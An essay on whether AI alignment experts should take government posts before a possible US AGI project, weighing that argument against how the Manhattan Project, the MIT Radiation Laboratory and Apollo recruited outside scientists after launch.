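# How wartime crash programs recruited outside scientists after launch, and whether AI alignment experts must be in government beforehand

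## The argument for placing alignment experts early, and the history cited against it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Most people with this expertise work for AI companies, universities or nonprofit research groups. A few work for governments, and some career advisers want more of them to do so. One reason is that a government might someday build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do, or might take charge of the companies building it. On this view, anyone who wants alignment taken seriously in such a project should be in a government post years before it starts.

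The history of large government science seems to count against placing alignment experts in government early. A crash program is a state-funded technical effort that puts speed ahead of cost and normal procedure. The United States ran three well-known ones in the middle of the twentieth century: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar; and NASA's Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. After launch, all three took in many outside experts, meaning people who worked for universities, companies or other bodies outside the government when the program began. Physicists left their campuses in 1940 and were building radar sets a few months later, so perhaps alignment experts can also wait until a program recruits them.

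### The argument and its premises

Early placement means putting experts in government posts before the program that would need them exists. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A government, most likely that of the United States, may run a project to build AGI.
2. Alignment experts inside that project would affect how it turns out.
3. Experts who arrive after launch come too late.
4. So some alignment experts should take government posts now.

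The argument requires only a fair chance of a government project, and its conclusion is only that some experts should move. But someone could accept the first two premises and still think that alignment experts should stay where they are, keep learning, and join a project once it exists. Premise 3 is needed to show that they should join the government beforehand, and it is the premise that can be tested against the history of crash programs.

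### Whether there will be a project to join

The best-known forecast of a government AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected some form of US project by 2027 or 2028. In this account, AI systems improve every year until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens Washington, perhaps a system that helps novices make biological weapons or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies, and Congress funds the project. Aschenbrenner compares this to March 2020, when within a few weeks the country went from dismissing Covid-19 to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its annual output.

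Aschenbrenner thinks the government will probably work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the firms that own the data centers. He does not expect literal nationalization. In his forecast, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be heavily vetted, constantly monitored and limited in their freedom to leave.

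That picture supports premise 1 but is in tension with premise 3. The few hundred researchers already work for companies when the project starts, and they join it along with their employers. An alignment expert who wanted to be among them would do better to work for a leading AI company than for a federal agency. A defender of early placement can reply that someone in government has to write the contract, decide what safety work it requires, and judge whether the company has done it. That takes in-house competence, the technical skill of a government's own staff, which a company's employees cannot supply.

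The idea also has some official backing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its annual report on November 19, 2024. In the chapter *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this came first among the report's 32 recommendations. The commissioners set a high bar for AGI, defining it as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A program with that goal would still have years of work left after building an AI that could do most office jobs.

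As of early December 2026, the government has not launched such a program. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump opened on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025), but the Mission's purpose is to use AI for scientific discovery. The Department of Energy leads it, and it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that about 15 agencies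 had committed more than $5 billion and that companies had added $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the Mission, and both chambers had refused the $1.2 billion that the White House wanted for the department's AI and quantum office. The Mission's director, Darío Gil, calls it a "decade-long endeavor" and says that funding limits it, whereas a crash program, by definition, is not held back by funding in this way.

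The other new body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts and report to the president and the White House chief of staff. Besides Clayton, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. According to Wasinger and Yang's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026), it has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend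 what the federal government should do. It will also carry out an accord between the White House and six AI developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. These tasks are all coordination and advice, whereas an AGI project would need researchers, computers and orders to build a model, none of which the Force's announced brief provides.

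Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported in June that Trump has also said the government might take a partial stake in AI companies. Part ownership would not create a project either, but it would give officials a say in what the companies do. This points to a difficulty for premise 1, because the government could tighten its hold on AI development one step at a time, through contracts, security rules, inspectors and shareholdings, without a launch that experts could arrive before or after. There might still be a case for having alignment experts in government, but it would be for having them there whenever the next rule is under discussion, and we could learn much less about that from the crash programs.

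### What the experts would do once inside

Premise 2 deserves more attention than it gets. Aschenbrenner gives an example of the kind of decision at stake. The project's alignment measurements have become ambiguous, and there are signs that the next generation of systems may go wrong. Meanwhile, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. Somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Someone who can tell whether the measurements or the model is at fault would clearly be useful in that meeting.

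Officials may not listen to the experts. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, and thinks only that private companies would do worse. Premise 2 could also be true because the experts make the project turn out worse. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in its 2026 review of jobs in "AI safety in national security", warns that people in these roles may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. The presence of respected alignment experts could, for example, reassure officials who ought to be worried.

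### Four ways of being too late

"Too late" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence. The premise contains four separate claims.

The speed claim is that a project cannot assemble a capable team fast enough. Recruiting good people, relocating them and getting them to work together takes time, and an AGI project might have little. A program that began with almost no technical staff and was doing useful work within months would count against this claim. How relevant such a case is depends on how long an AGI project would last. A six-month delay matters far more in the "insane year" of rapid change that Aschenbrenner describes than in a five-year program.

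The supply claim is that too few suitable people exist outside government for a project to recruit. A quick hiring campaign in the past proves little by itself against this claim, since a recruiter who can hire quickly when universities are full of physicists may still fail when the whole field is very small. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds tools to check how AI chips are being used, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers in the world work on that problem, which is a neighboring specialty to alignment. Testing the claim requires comparing the number of experts who existed at each program's launch with the number the program needed.

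The access claim is that the government cannot bring in alignment experts soon enough, even if they exist and are willing to serve. Civil service hiring is slow, pay is lower than in industry, and secret work requires a security clearance, which is given after a background check. Past programs are evidence against this claim only to the extent that they got around these obstacles with methods a program today could also use. A wartime government could do things that a peacetime agency cannot, so Apollo, a Cold War program, is the better guide to hiring without a general mobilization.

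The influence claim is different because it can be true even if every expert arrives within a month. On this view, other people will by then have made the main decisions: who is in charge, which companies get the contracts, what the project must achieve and how much time it will allow for testing. Latecomers would then work on details of a plan they had no part in making. Testing this claim requires cases in which people who joined after launch changed a major decision, or tried to and failed, rather than counts of how many people joined.

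Any one of the four would be enough to make premise 3 true, so an objector has to rebut them all. Historical evidence against speed and access would not refute the premise if it left influence unanswered.

The four claims do not support the conclusion equally well. If the bottleneck is the supply of alignment experts, moving one from a company to a federal agency does not increase the total, and the natural remedy is to train more. If the problem is access, a government could clear a reserve of outside experts in advance and leave them in their present jobs. If the problem is speed, a list of people who had already agreed to serve would help a great deal. The claim about influence most directly supports placing experts in government beforehand, since the people who shape a program at its start tend to be those whom officials already know and consult. But a trusted outside adviser might have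 as much influence as an employee.

### The advice that people now get

80,000 Hours is the clearest example of an organization that tells people concerned about AI risk to consider national security work. Its review gives mostly present-day reasons. The US government's defense budget shapes what AI companies build, so people inside can press for particular safety features. The government also has unusual power to defend against other people's misuse of AI. And relatively few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI, so each additional person who does is more valuable. These reasons don't depend on a future AGI project, so someone could reject premise 3 and still take the job because of them.

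The review supports the access claim when it says that entry is slow and that many roles require a clearance. Most government roles also require US citizenship, so foreign researchers usually cannot be placed early, and joining after launch as an employee, contractor or adviser may be their only way in. The review also says that many of these roles need less technical skill than people expect, and that clear writing, social skills and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. The person placed early may therefore be less a researcher than someone who knows which researchers to call, and a government would need far fewer people like that than it would researchers.

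However, the review also lists drawbacks unrelated to timing. A new recruit risks doing harm, may have no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety, and will have to be comfortable serving American interests specifically. One might add the loss of the research that the expert would otherwise have done. These drawbacks apply even if no project ever starts, while the benefit claimed in premise 3 depends on one starting.

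Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organization's podcast, makes a related argument about Congress. He expects serious limits on AI development only after another alarming incident, and thinks that what lawmakers then do "will depend on the ideas lying around". This applies the influence claim to proposals instead of people. Proposals can be kept ready at a university as easily as in a ministry, so the argument supports preparing early but doesn't settle where to do it.

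80,000 Hours reports that many technical staff at AI companies, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think it will become possible to hand AI research over to AI systems sometime from 2027 to 2029. On Aschenbrenner's dates, a project would begin by 2028. Someone who applies for a government job in December 2026 and waits for a clearance might therefore start at about the same time as the project. The advice to join years ahead makes more sense on slower forecasts, such as 80,000 Hours' own estimate that AGI is more likely than not by 2035.

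### The objection from history

The three programs that seem to tell against premise 3 differed a good deal in purpose and size.

The Manhattan Project, which the US Army took over in 1942, built the first atomic bombs, including the two that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. At its peak in 1944, nearly 130,000 people worked on it, most of them construction workers and plant operators employed by contractors. Before the Army took over, two civilian bodies had paid for much of the research. President Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in June 1940 under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution. A year later he placed it within the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also under Bush. Both bodies mainly contracted research out to universities and companies, which used their own staff.

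The NDRC created the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at MIT in the autumn of 1940 to develop microwave radar compact enough to fit in an aircraft. Its staff grew from a few dozen people to nearly 4,000 by the time it closed at the end of 1945. Its scientists worked for MIT throughout, so a physicist could spend the whole war on a military program without becoming a government employee.

NASA opened in October 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, and Apollo astronauts made six landings between July 1969 and December 1972. At the peak in the mid-1960s, around 400,000 people worked on NASA's programs, more than nine in ten of them for companies and universities. Unlike the two wartime programs, NASA inherited a large technical staff of about 8,000 people from an older federal aeronautics agency.

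This is a reconstruction of the objection, not any one author's text. When the Manhattan Project and the Radiation Laboratory began, hardly any of the scientists who would make them succeed held government posts. The organizers recruited them after launch, quickly and in large numbers, and several went on to run major parts of the work. NASA started with more staff of its own but also brought in most of its labor from outside after launch. All three programs achieved their goals. An AGI project would resemble them in the ways that matter, so its alignment experts could also arrive after launch, and premise 3 is false.

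This argument works logically against the claim that a crash program can never recruit its experts late, because one clear case is enough to refute that claim. Most defenders of early placement would say something weaker, that latecomers tend to achieve less than people already in place, and three cases do not refute a tendency. The three cases are also famous because they worked, so the list would leave out a program that failed because it could not find its experts in time.

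The objection is most open to doubt in assuming that alignment experts resemble the wartime physicists. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and the objection relies on one. So do the commissioners and the White House, who invoke the Manhattan Project for its urgency and scale. One difference seems especially important. The physicists hurried to MIT and Los Alamos came to make a technology work, and everyone in charge wanted them there as soon as possible, whereas an alignment expert might say that the technology is not ready. The closer counterparts are the people who worried about radiation doses in the Manhattan Project or about fire in the Apollo spacecraft, and a program could be very good at recruiting bomb designers while giving such people little say.

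The same history can also support placing experts early. Aschenbrenner describes how slowly the bomb effort started. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt by letter in 1939, but the committee that followed did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his experiments, and the American committee ignored a 1941 British report for months. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought that slow officials delayed the work by at least a year. A few well-placed experts inside the government might have saved some of that time, although an alignment expert may not want an AGI project to start sooner. Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale effort from December 1941. If the program is dated from 1939 instead, many of the scientists who look like prompt recruits joined two or three years after it began.

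## What counts as the start of a crash program

We could date the start of the bomb program to December 1941 or to several other points, and radar and Apollo also have more than one possible starting date. Harold Urey, a Columbia University chemist who ran a large part of the early uranium work, joined eight months after the program started if we date it from October 1939, but eighteen months before it started if we date it from December 1941. An earlier launch date makes the list of successful latecomers longer, so people can choose a date that favors their view on whether experts must be in place beforehand.

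### Bush's group and the founding of the NDRC

The earliest plausible start for the radar program is a series of conversations in the winter of 1939–40, in which four men who ran scientific institutions discussed how American science could help in a war they expected the country to enter. They were Vannevar Bush of the Carnegie Institution, Harvard president James Conant, MIT president Karl Compton, and Frank Jewett, who led both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. They had no program, budget or staff. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, Bush was dismayed to learn that the armed forces had little idea what science could offer them, and that scientists did not know what the forces needed. In 1936 the Army's General Staff had halved spending on research and development because it thought the Army's weapons were good enough.

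Jewett did not think the National Academy was the right body to organize the work. It could answer questions from the government but not start projects of its own, and under a federal ruling it had to find its own working funds when it administered research for an agency. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal agency for flight research, was a better model. It received money from Congress and could give contracts to universities and companies. Bush, who had chaired NACA since October 1939, asked its executive secretary to draft a bill for a similar committee that would cover weapons other than aircraft.

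On June 12, 1940, with the German army driving toward Paris, Bush took the plan to President Roosevelt in a meeting arranged through Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a Department of Energy history. Roosevelt thought an order would be quicker than an act of Congress, and on June 27 the Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet secretaries, issued the order creating the NDRC. Conant, Compton and Jewett each took charge of a division. The United States did not enter the war for another seventeen months.

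The new committee's first job was to find out what scientists and equipment the country had. Jewett and Conant wrote to universities and colleges to ask, and an aide compiled the replies into a volume that became known as the NDRC's "bible". One proposal was to build large central laboratories and staff them from the campuses, but that would have taken a lot of time and disrupted teaching and industrial research. Bush preferred research contracts, and the NDRC signed more than two hundred with educational institutions in its first year.

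During that year, the NDRC paid for research but left engineering development to the Army and Navy, where it lagged badly, and nobody was doing enough about military medicine. Roosevelt created the OSRD on June 28, 1941, to address both problems. Congress funded it directly, and Bush, its director, reported to the President.

The contract that opened the Radiation Laboratory in October 1940 thus came fairly late in the radar effort. Compton's division already had a microwave section under Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist with a private laboratory. Its members had spent the summer surveying American radar work, and in September British visitors had shown them the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced far more microwave power than any American device. The physicists who reached MIT that autumn joined a project that others had been preparing for months. We could even date the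 start to the 1930s, since Navy researchers first detected an aircraft by pulse radar in December 1934.

All this supports acting early. Bush's group had a plan ready when the fall of France made the President willing to approve one, and without the winter's talks the laboratory would probably have opened later. But the group acted early without moving into full-time government work. Conant and Compton kept running their universities, and Bush ran a private institution while chairing NACA. The NACA position did help Bush, because it gave him a model to copy and someone to draft the bill. Personal acquaintance also helped. Jewett had known Bush since 1917, when both worked on detecting submarines.

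### The Uranium Committee, early and slow

The government had an official committee on uranium while Bush and his friends were still only talking. Refugee physicists had brought it about. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all from Hungary, feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb first. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy, briefed the Navy, but nothing came of it. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that a Navy adviser telephoned a colleague afterwards to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

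Einstein's letter had more effect. After a friend read him the case in October, Roosevelt appointed the three-member Advisory Committee on Uranium, made up of Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It first met on October 21, 1939, with the three Hungarians as guests. Szilard wrote that they had meant to ask only for the government's blessing, so that they could raise private money. When funding came up anyway, he asked for a few thousand dollars to buy graphite, which slows neutrons and so might make a chain reaction possible. The Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, objected that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale rather than weapons wins wars. Wigner politely replied that in that case someone should perhaps take a second look at the Army's budget, and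 Adamson told them they could have the money.

Five days later, Szilard (1939) proposed to Briggs, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, an experiment with about 100 metric tons of graphite. Briggs and the two officers recommended buying four tons. Their November 1 report mentioned a possible bomb, but the first $6,000 did not come until February 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring.

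Szilard threatened to publish his calculations unless the government took an interest. Einstein told the White House about the threat, and this helped bring about a second meeting in April 1940. Briggs at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi on grounds of secrecy, although they were doing the work. Urey then persuaded him to appoint the active researchers as a technical subcommittee, but Briggs opened its meeting by announcing that he would dissolve it when the meeting ended. The sums under discussion had reached about half a million dollars. If the money were wasted, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad if the advice had come from people who were not long-standing American citizens.

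In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under the NDRC. Bush removed the officers and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. In November Columbia got its first NDRC contract, for $40,000, and used it to hire Szilard at $4,000 a year. Szilard could therefore do the same secret work as a university employee, even though the government would not let him sit on the committee. Money remained scarce for another year. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official 1945 account, gives a total of about $300,000 for the uranium projects approved by November 1941. By then the Radiation Laboratory, a year younger than Briggs's committee, had a budget of several million dollars.

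Briggs was not solely to blame for the delay. The science was uncertain, and in 1939 even Fermi thought a bomb unlikely. Until the NDRC took over, the committee also depended on the Army and Navy for funds. After June 1940 Briggs reported to Bush, who had access to money but doubted that uranium research would produce results in time for the war. Bush was therefore responsible for part of the second year's delay.

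Still, the committee existed more than two years before the full-scale effort, with the President's backing and a senior government scientist as its chair. If being in government early were enough, it should have done better. A defender of early placement can answer that the wrong people held the posts, because Briggs had the authority while three of the country's best nuclear physicists served only as consultants. That seems to me a fair reply, but it makes early placement harder to achieve. An expert would need a post with a budget and the power to make decisions, and a new recruit to a federal agency may wait a long time for one.

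### From the MAUD report to Los Alamos

British scientists did more than Briggs's committee to turn uranium research into a bomb program. The British government had set up the MAUD Committee in 1940 to study whether a bomb was possible. The committee concluded that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most readily, would make an enormous explosion, and that such a bomb would fit in existing aircraft and could be ready in about two years. In May 1941, an American review led by Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had concluded much more vaguely that a bomb was possible at some point, but certainly not before 1945.

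Bush and Conant saw a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941. Briggs received the British reports too, but the visiting physicist Mark Oliphant discovered that summer that he had locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) repeats this story from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. The detail is damning, but Briggs was not keeping the findings from his superiors, because the NDRC's London office had sent Bush and Conant their own copy.

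The decisions then came one at a time. On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further approval. On December 6, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the scientists on the uranium section. The program was then about sixteen small research projects. The Army began to organize its part in June 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge on September 17. By then Arthur Compton had gathered the chain-reaction work at a laboratory in Chicago, and teams elsewhere were competing to find the best way to separate uranium-235. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, a few weeks after Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his staff reached New Mexico in March 1943 to open the bomb-design laboratory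 at Los Alamos.

Any of these could serve as the launch. Gosling concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", and sees each step as following from the ones before. I think December 1941 is the best choice, because that is when the people in charge stopped exploring whether a bomb was worthwhile and committed to building one.

### The Moon program's long preparation

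NACA, which Bush had used as a model, later supplied NASA's first staff. Nobody would date the Moon program from 1915, when Congress created NACA, but its laboratories had engineers who knew how to test aircraft and work with manufacturers. In September 1958, a month before NASA opened, Robert Gilruth was gathering a group at the Langley laboratory in Virginia to put an American into orbit.

When President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing on May 25, 1961, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, on a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit. Gilruth had warned Kennedy that a landing might not be possible. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a record of a 1989 discussion among six Apollo managers, the engineer Maxime Faget recalled that he and his colleagues had thought about flying around the Moon, then orbiting it, then landing, but had never considered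 how to do it all within ten years. Another manager, Owen Morris, recalled that NASA took almost two more years to choose a method of getting there.

Kennedy's speech in May 1961 made the Moon landing a national commitment, but NASA and its spaceflight team had already existed for two and a half years. That makes May 1961 too late a starting date for measuring how quickly the government could build such a team from nothing.

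### Counting the months

The tables below give the number of calendar months from each candidate date to the month a person joined. A plus sign means the person joined after that date and so counts as late, a minus sign means they joined before it, and zero means they joined in the same month. The tables use January 1940 for the winter talks, and July for any start known only by its year or as mid-year.

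| Radar recruit | Joined | Talks, Jan 1940 | NDRC, June 1940 | Contract, Oct 1940 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alfred Loomis, head of the microwave section | About July 1940 | +6 | +1 | −3 |
| Lee DuBridge, laboratory director | Oct 1940 | +9 | +4 | 0 |
| Edward Purcell, physicist | Feb 1941 (full time) | +13 | +8 | +4 |
| Gerald Tape, physicist | Feb 1942 | +25 | +20 | +16 |

Purcell and Tape joined after the program started, whichever start date we use. Tape joined well over a year after the contract, going by the date in *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, an interview on ETHW, an online archive of engineering history. DuBridge joined nine months after the start if we count him as joining Bush's effort, or exactly at the start if we count him as founding a new laboratory.

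The dates for the bomb come from the committee and laboratory rosters in *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a reference page from the American Institute of Physics.

| Bomb recruit | Joined | Uranium Committee, Oct 1939 | "All out" effort, Dec 1941 | Groves, Sept 1942 | Los Alamos, Mar 1943 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harold Urey, technical adviser | June 1940 | +8 | −18 | −27 | −33 |
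| Arthur Compton, head of the review | Apr 1941 | +18 | −8 | −17 | −23 |
| George Kistiakowsky, member of the review | Sept 1941 | +23 | −3 | −12 | −18 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, head of fast-neutron research | June 1942 | +32 | +6 | −3 | −9 |
| George Kistiakowsky, at Los Alamos | About Jan 1944 | +51 | +25 | +16 | +10 |

Everyone here joined after the program started if it began in 1939, but only Kistiakowsky's second job came after the start if we date it from when Groves took over. A smaller change in the start date, to the MAUD report's arrival in July 1941, moves Kistiakowsky's first job from three months before the start to two months after it. Oppenheimer's date is also open to question, because Arthur Compton was already funding his theoretical work at Berkeley before Oppenheimer took charge of the fast-neutron research.

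Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, appears twice because the date a scientist joined a program can be as hard to pin down as the date it began. He was running the implosion program at Los Alamos by early 1944, which makes him look like a latecomer, but he had also helped review the case for a bomb before the United States committed to building one. Robert Bacher is a similar case. He was new to bomb work when he began leading experimental physics at Los Alamos at its start, more than three years after the Uranium Committee first met. But he had already done war research at the Radiation Laboratory, which he had decided to join around Christmas 1940.

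| Moon recruit | Joined | NASA, Oct 1958 | Kennedy, May 1961 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Christopher Kraft, at NACA | 1945 | −159 | −190 |
| Maxime Faget, at NACA | 1946 | −147 | −178 |
| Owen Morris, at NACA | 1948 | −123 | −154 |
| Owen Morris, on Apollo | 1962 | +45 | +14 |
| George Mueller, head of human spaceflight | 1963 | +57 | +26 |

Dating the start from NASA's opening or from Kennedy's speech gives the same result for these four people, although it would not for anyone hired between the two. Kraft and Faget were in government more than a decade before either date, and Mueller arrived well after both. Someone who has long been in government can still join a program late. Morris spent about fourteen years on aerodynamics at Langley before he moved to Apollo, where he eventually managed the program office. Five of the six managers who spoke in 1989 had come up through NACA, but senior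 figures at a reunion are not a representative sample of NASA's staff.

The right date depends on which claim we are testing. For the speed claim, it makes sense to count from when organizers had both the money and the authority to hire, which was October 1940 for the Radiation Laboratory and December 1941 for the bomb. Nobody could have recruited hundreds of physicists for Briggs in 1939, so the earlier years are weak evidence of how fast a determined government can build a team. Those years matter much more for the influence claim, because the people involved then helped decide whether there would be a program and who would run it. An objector can't fairly date the start to 1939 to argue that Urey and Arthur Compton joined late, and then date it to December 1941 to show how quickly the program grew.

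Scientists can contribute to a program early without joining the government. Urey advised Briggs while working for Columbia, and Arthur Compton led his review from the University of Chicago. If we date the launch to December 1941, both men were involved before it without having to become federal employees. Their cases are better evidence for consulting outside experts early than for moving them into government.

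The start of an AGI project could be just as hard to date. Suppose the US government starts one in 2028. Historians might count from that year, from the Genesis Mission order of November 2025, or from the Super Intelligence Force of October 2026. An alignment expert who takes a federal post this month would be more than a year early if they count from 2028, but already late if they count from either of the earlier dates.

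## How fast a team can be assembled: the Radiation Laboratory

The MIT Radiation Laboratory is probably the strongest counterexample to the speed claim. The NDRC approved the laboratory's first contract on October 25, 1940. Seven weeks later about 30 physicists worked there, and by early January they had a microwave radar running on a rooftop. The United States was not yet at war, and few of the physicists had worked on radar before.

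### From the magnetron to thirty physicists

Radar finds an object by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. Microwaves, which are only centimeters long, suit radar because a small antenna can focus them into a narrow beam. An aircraft can carry such an antenna, and the narrow beam separates targets that a longer-wave set would show as one. The difficulty was generating enough power. The best American tube produced about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimeters. Two physicists at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron in February 1940. When Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the one that the British brought to America, it produced about 15 kilowatts.

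Edward Bowen, a radar scientist with the British mission, showed the magnetron to members of the Microwave Committee, the NDRC section under Alfred Loomis, on September 19, 1940. But *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter 1968), the official history of the OSRD, puts the first showing on the weekend of September 28, when both groups were Loomis's guests at Tuxedo Park, New York. That weekend they agreed that the most urgent job was a radar that would let night fighters find bombers. The British also urged the Americans to set up a large central laboratory like those in Britain.

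Choosing a site for the laboratory took most of the next three weeks. Unlike NACA, the NDRC had no power to run laboratories, so it needed an institution to run this one under contract. The organizers considered the Carnegie Institution, an airfield in Washington and space at Bell Telephone Laboratories before settling on MIT. MIT was near the sea, could get facilities at Boston's airport, and already had nearly twenty people working on microwaves, according to Baxter. Karl Compton, who was president of MIT and head of the NDRC's radar division, was reluctant because he worried about the effect on the campus, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later research center that took on some of the wartime staff. Compton gave way on October 17 but took no part in the formal decision. The committee voted for MIT the next day, and a week later the NDRC approved a contract for $455,000, or about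 $8 million in 2025 dollars.

Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who invented the cyclotron, declined to be director but agreed to help find staff. One of the first recruits was Lee DuBridge, who ran the physics department at the University of Rochester. According to the biographical article *Lee A. DuBridge*, DuBridge heard only that the work was secret and very important, took a train that evening, and accepted the directorship the next day at a hotel meeting with Lawrence and Loomis. DuBridge and Lawrence then went to see a physicist at Princeton, and DuBridge used a seminar at Indiana University to sound out others.

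The timing also helped, because MIT was due to host an annual conference on applied nuclear physics at the end of October, and about 600 scientists came. Loomis and Edward Bowles, an MIT engineer who served as the committee's secretary, arranged laboratory visits and special seminars on microwaves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, attendees noticed the unusual interest in microwaves and the number of private meetings. On October 30, Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at the Algonquin Club in Boston for about two dozen recruits, who signed secrecy agreements before they heard what the laboratory was for. The laboratory's core staff had signed up by the end of the conference.

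The group first met on November 11, in a secure part of the MIT campus, when the staff included about 20 scientists. They split the radar into components, such as the transmitter tube, the antenna and the receiver, and formed a section for each, plus one to make the parts work together. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist who soon became one of the laboratory's leaders, recalled that people "chose up just like a baseball team". By mid-December, twelve weeks after Bowen's demonstration, the staff had about 30 physicists and a handful of guards and stockroom men. Choosing a site and arranging the money had taken five of those weeks.

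### Growth to 1945

| Date | People at the laboratory |
|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 scientists |
| Mid-December 1940 | About 30 physicists and a few support staff |
| Start of 1942 | 450 in all |
| End of 1942 | More than 1,700 in all |
| August 1945 | 3,897 in all, including 1,189 scientists and engineers |

The figures for 1942 come from Baxter. When the staff peaked at nearly 4,000 in August 1945, three in ten were scientists or engineers. The other 1,301 men and 1,407 women included technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, secretaries and clerks. Using the total to show how many outside experts a program can absorb therefore overstates the number more than threefold. In all, 6,215 people worked there at one time or another.

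The laboratory gathered a few hundred people in a little over a year of peacetime, and grew to thousands only after the United States entered the war. In the week after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, DuBridge and a few colleagues began to discuss expansion. DuBridge estimated that the laboratory would need 3,000 people, six times its current size, if it was also to handle engineering design, small-scale production, installation, training and field repairs.

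### Recruiting through acquaintances

The laboratory could fill its first posts without advertising because its organizers already knew the people they wanted. Lawrence had invented the cyclotron, and he knew the people building cyclotrons in physics departments around the country. One of them was DuBridge, who built Rochester's cyclotron at Lawrence's urging, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Lawrence also knew the officials. Gosling reproduces a photograph from March 1940 of Lawrence, Bush, Conant, Loomis and both Compton brothers meeting at Berkeley to discuss Lawrence's next cyclotron. Within seven months, four of these six men had become the chairman of the NDRC, the head of its radar division, the head of its microwave section and the chief recruiter for the new laboratory.

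Senior recruits then brought junior ones. Rabi came from Columbia with two younger physicists, Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey. Lauriston Marshall, who had taught electrical engineering at Berkeley, arranged for his former student Louis Moose to follow in May 1941, as Moose recalled in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* (1991). F. Wheeler Loomis, the associate director (no relation to Alfred), returned to the University of Illinois in spring 1942 to recruit from its physics department. Russell O'Neal, then a new instructor there, described the visit in ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal* (1991). Several colleagues had already left for Cambridge, but those who stayed knew very little about their work, and O'Neal asked Loomis afterwards whether it involved nuclear physics.

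This way of recruiting made secrecy much less of an obstacle. Not many good applicants will respond to a stranger who refuses to describe the job, but DuBridge was willing to get on a train because the request came through people he trusted. Recruiters could also judge quality without a long selection process, since professors know which of their former students can build things. The disadvantage is that recruiters who rely on their contacts tend to hire people those contacts already know. The first recruits were overwhelmingly physicists, and a good radio engineer outside the universities was less likely to get a call.

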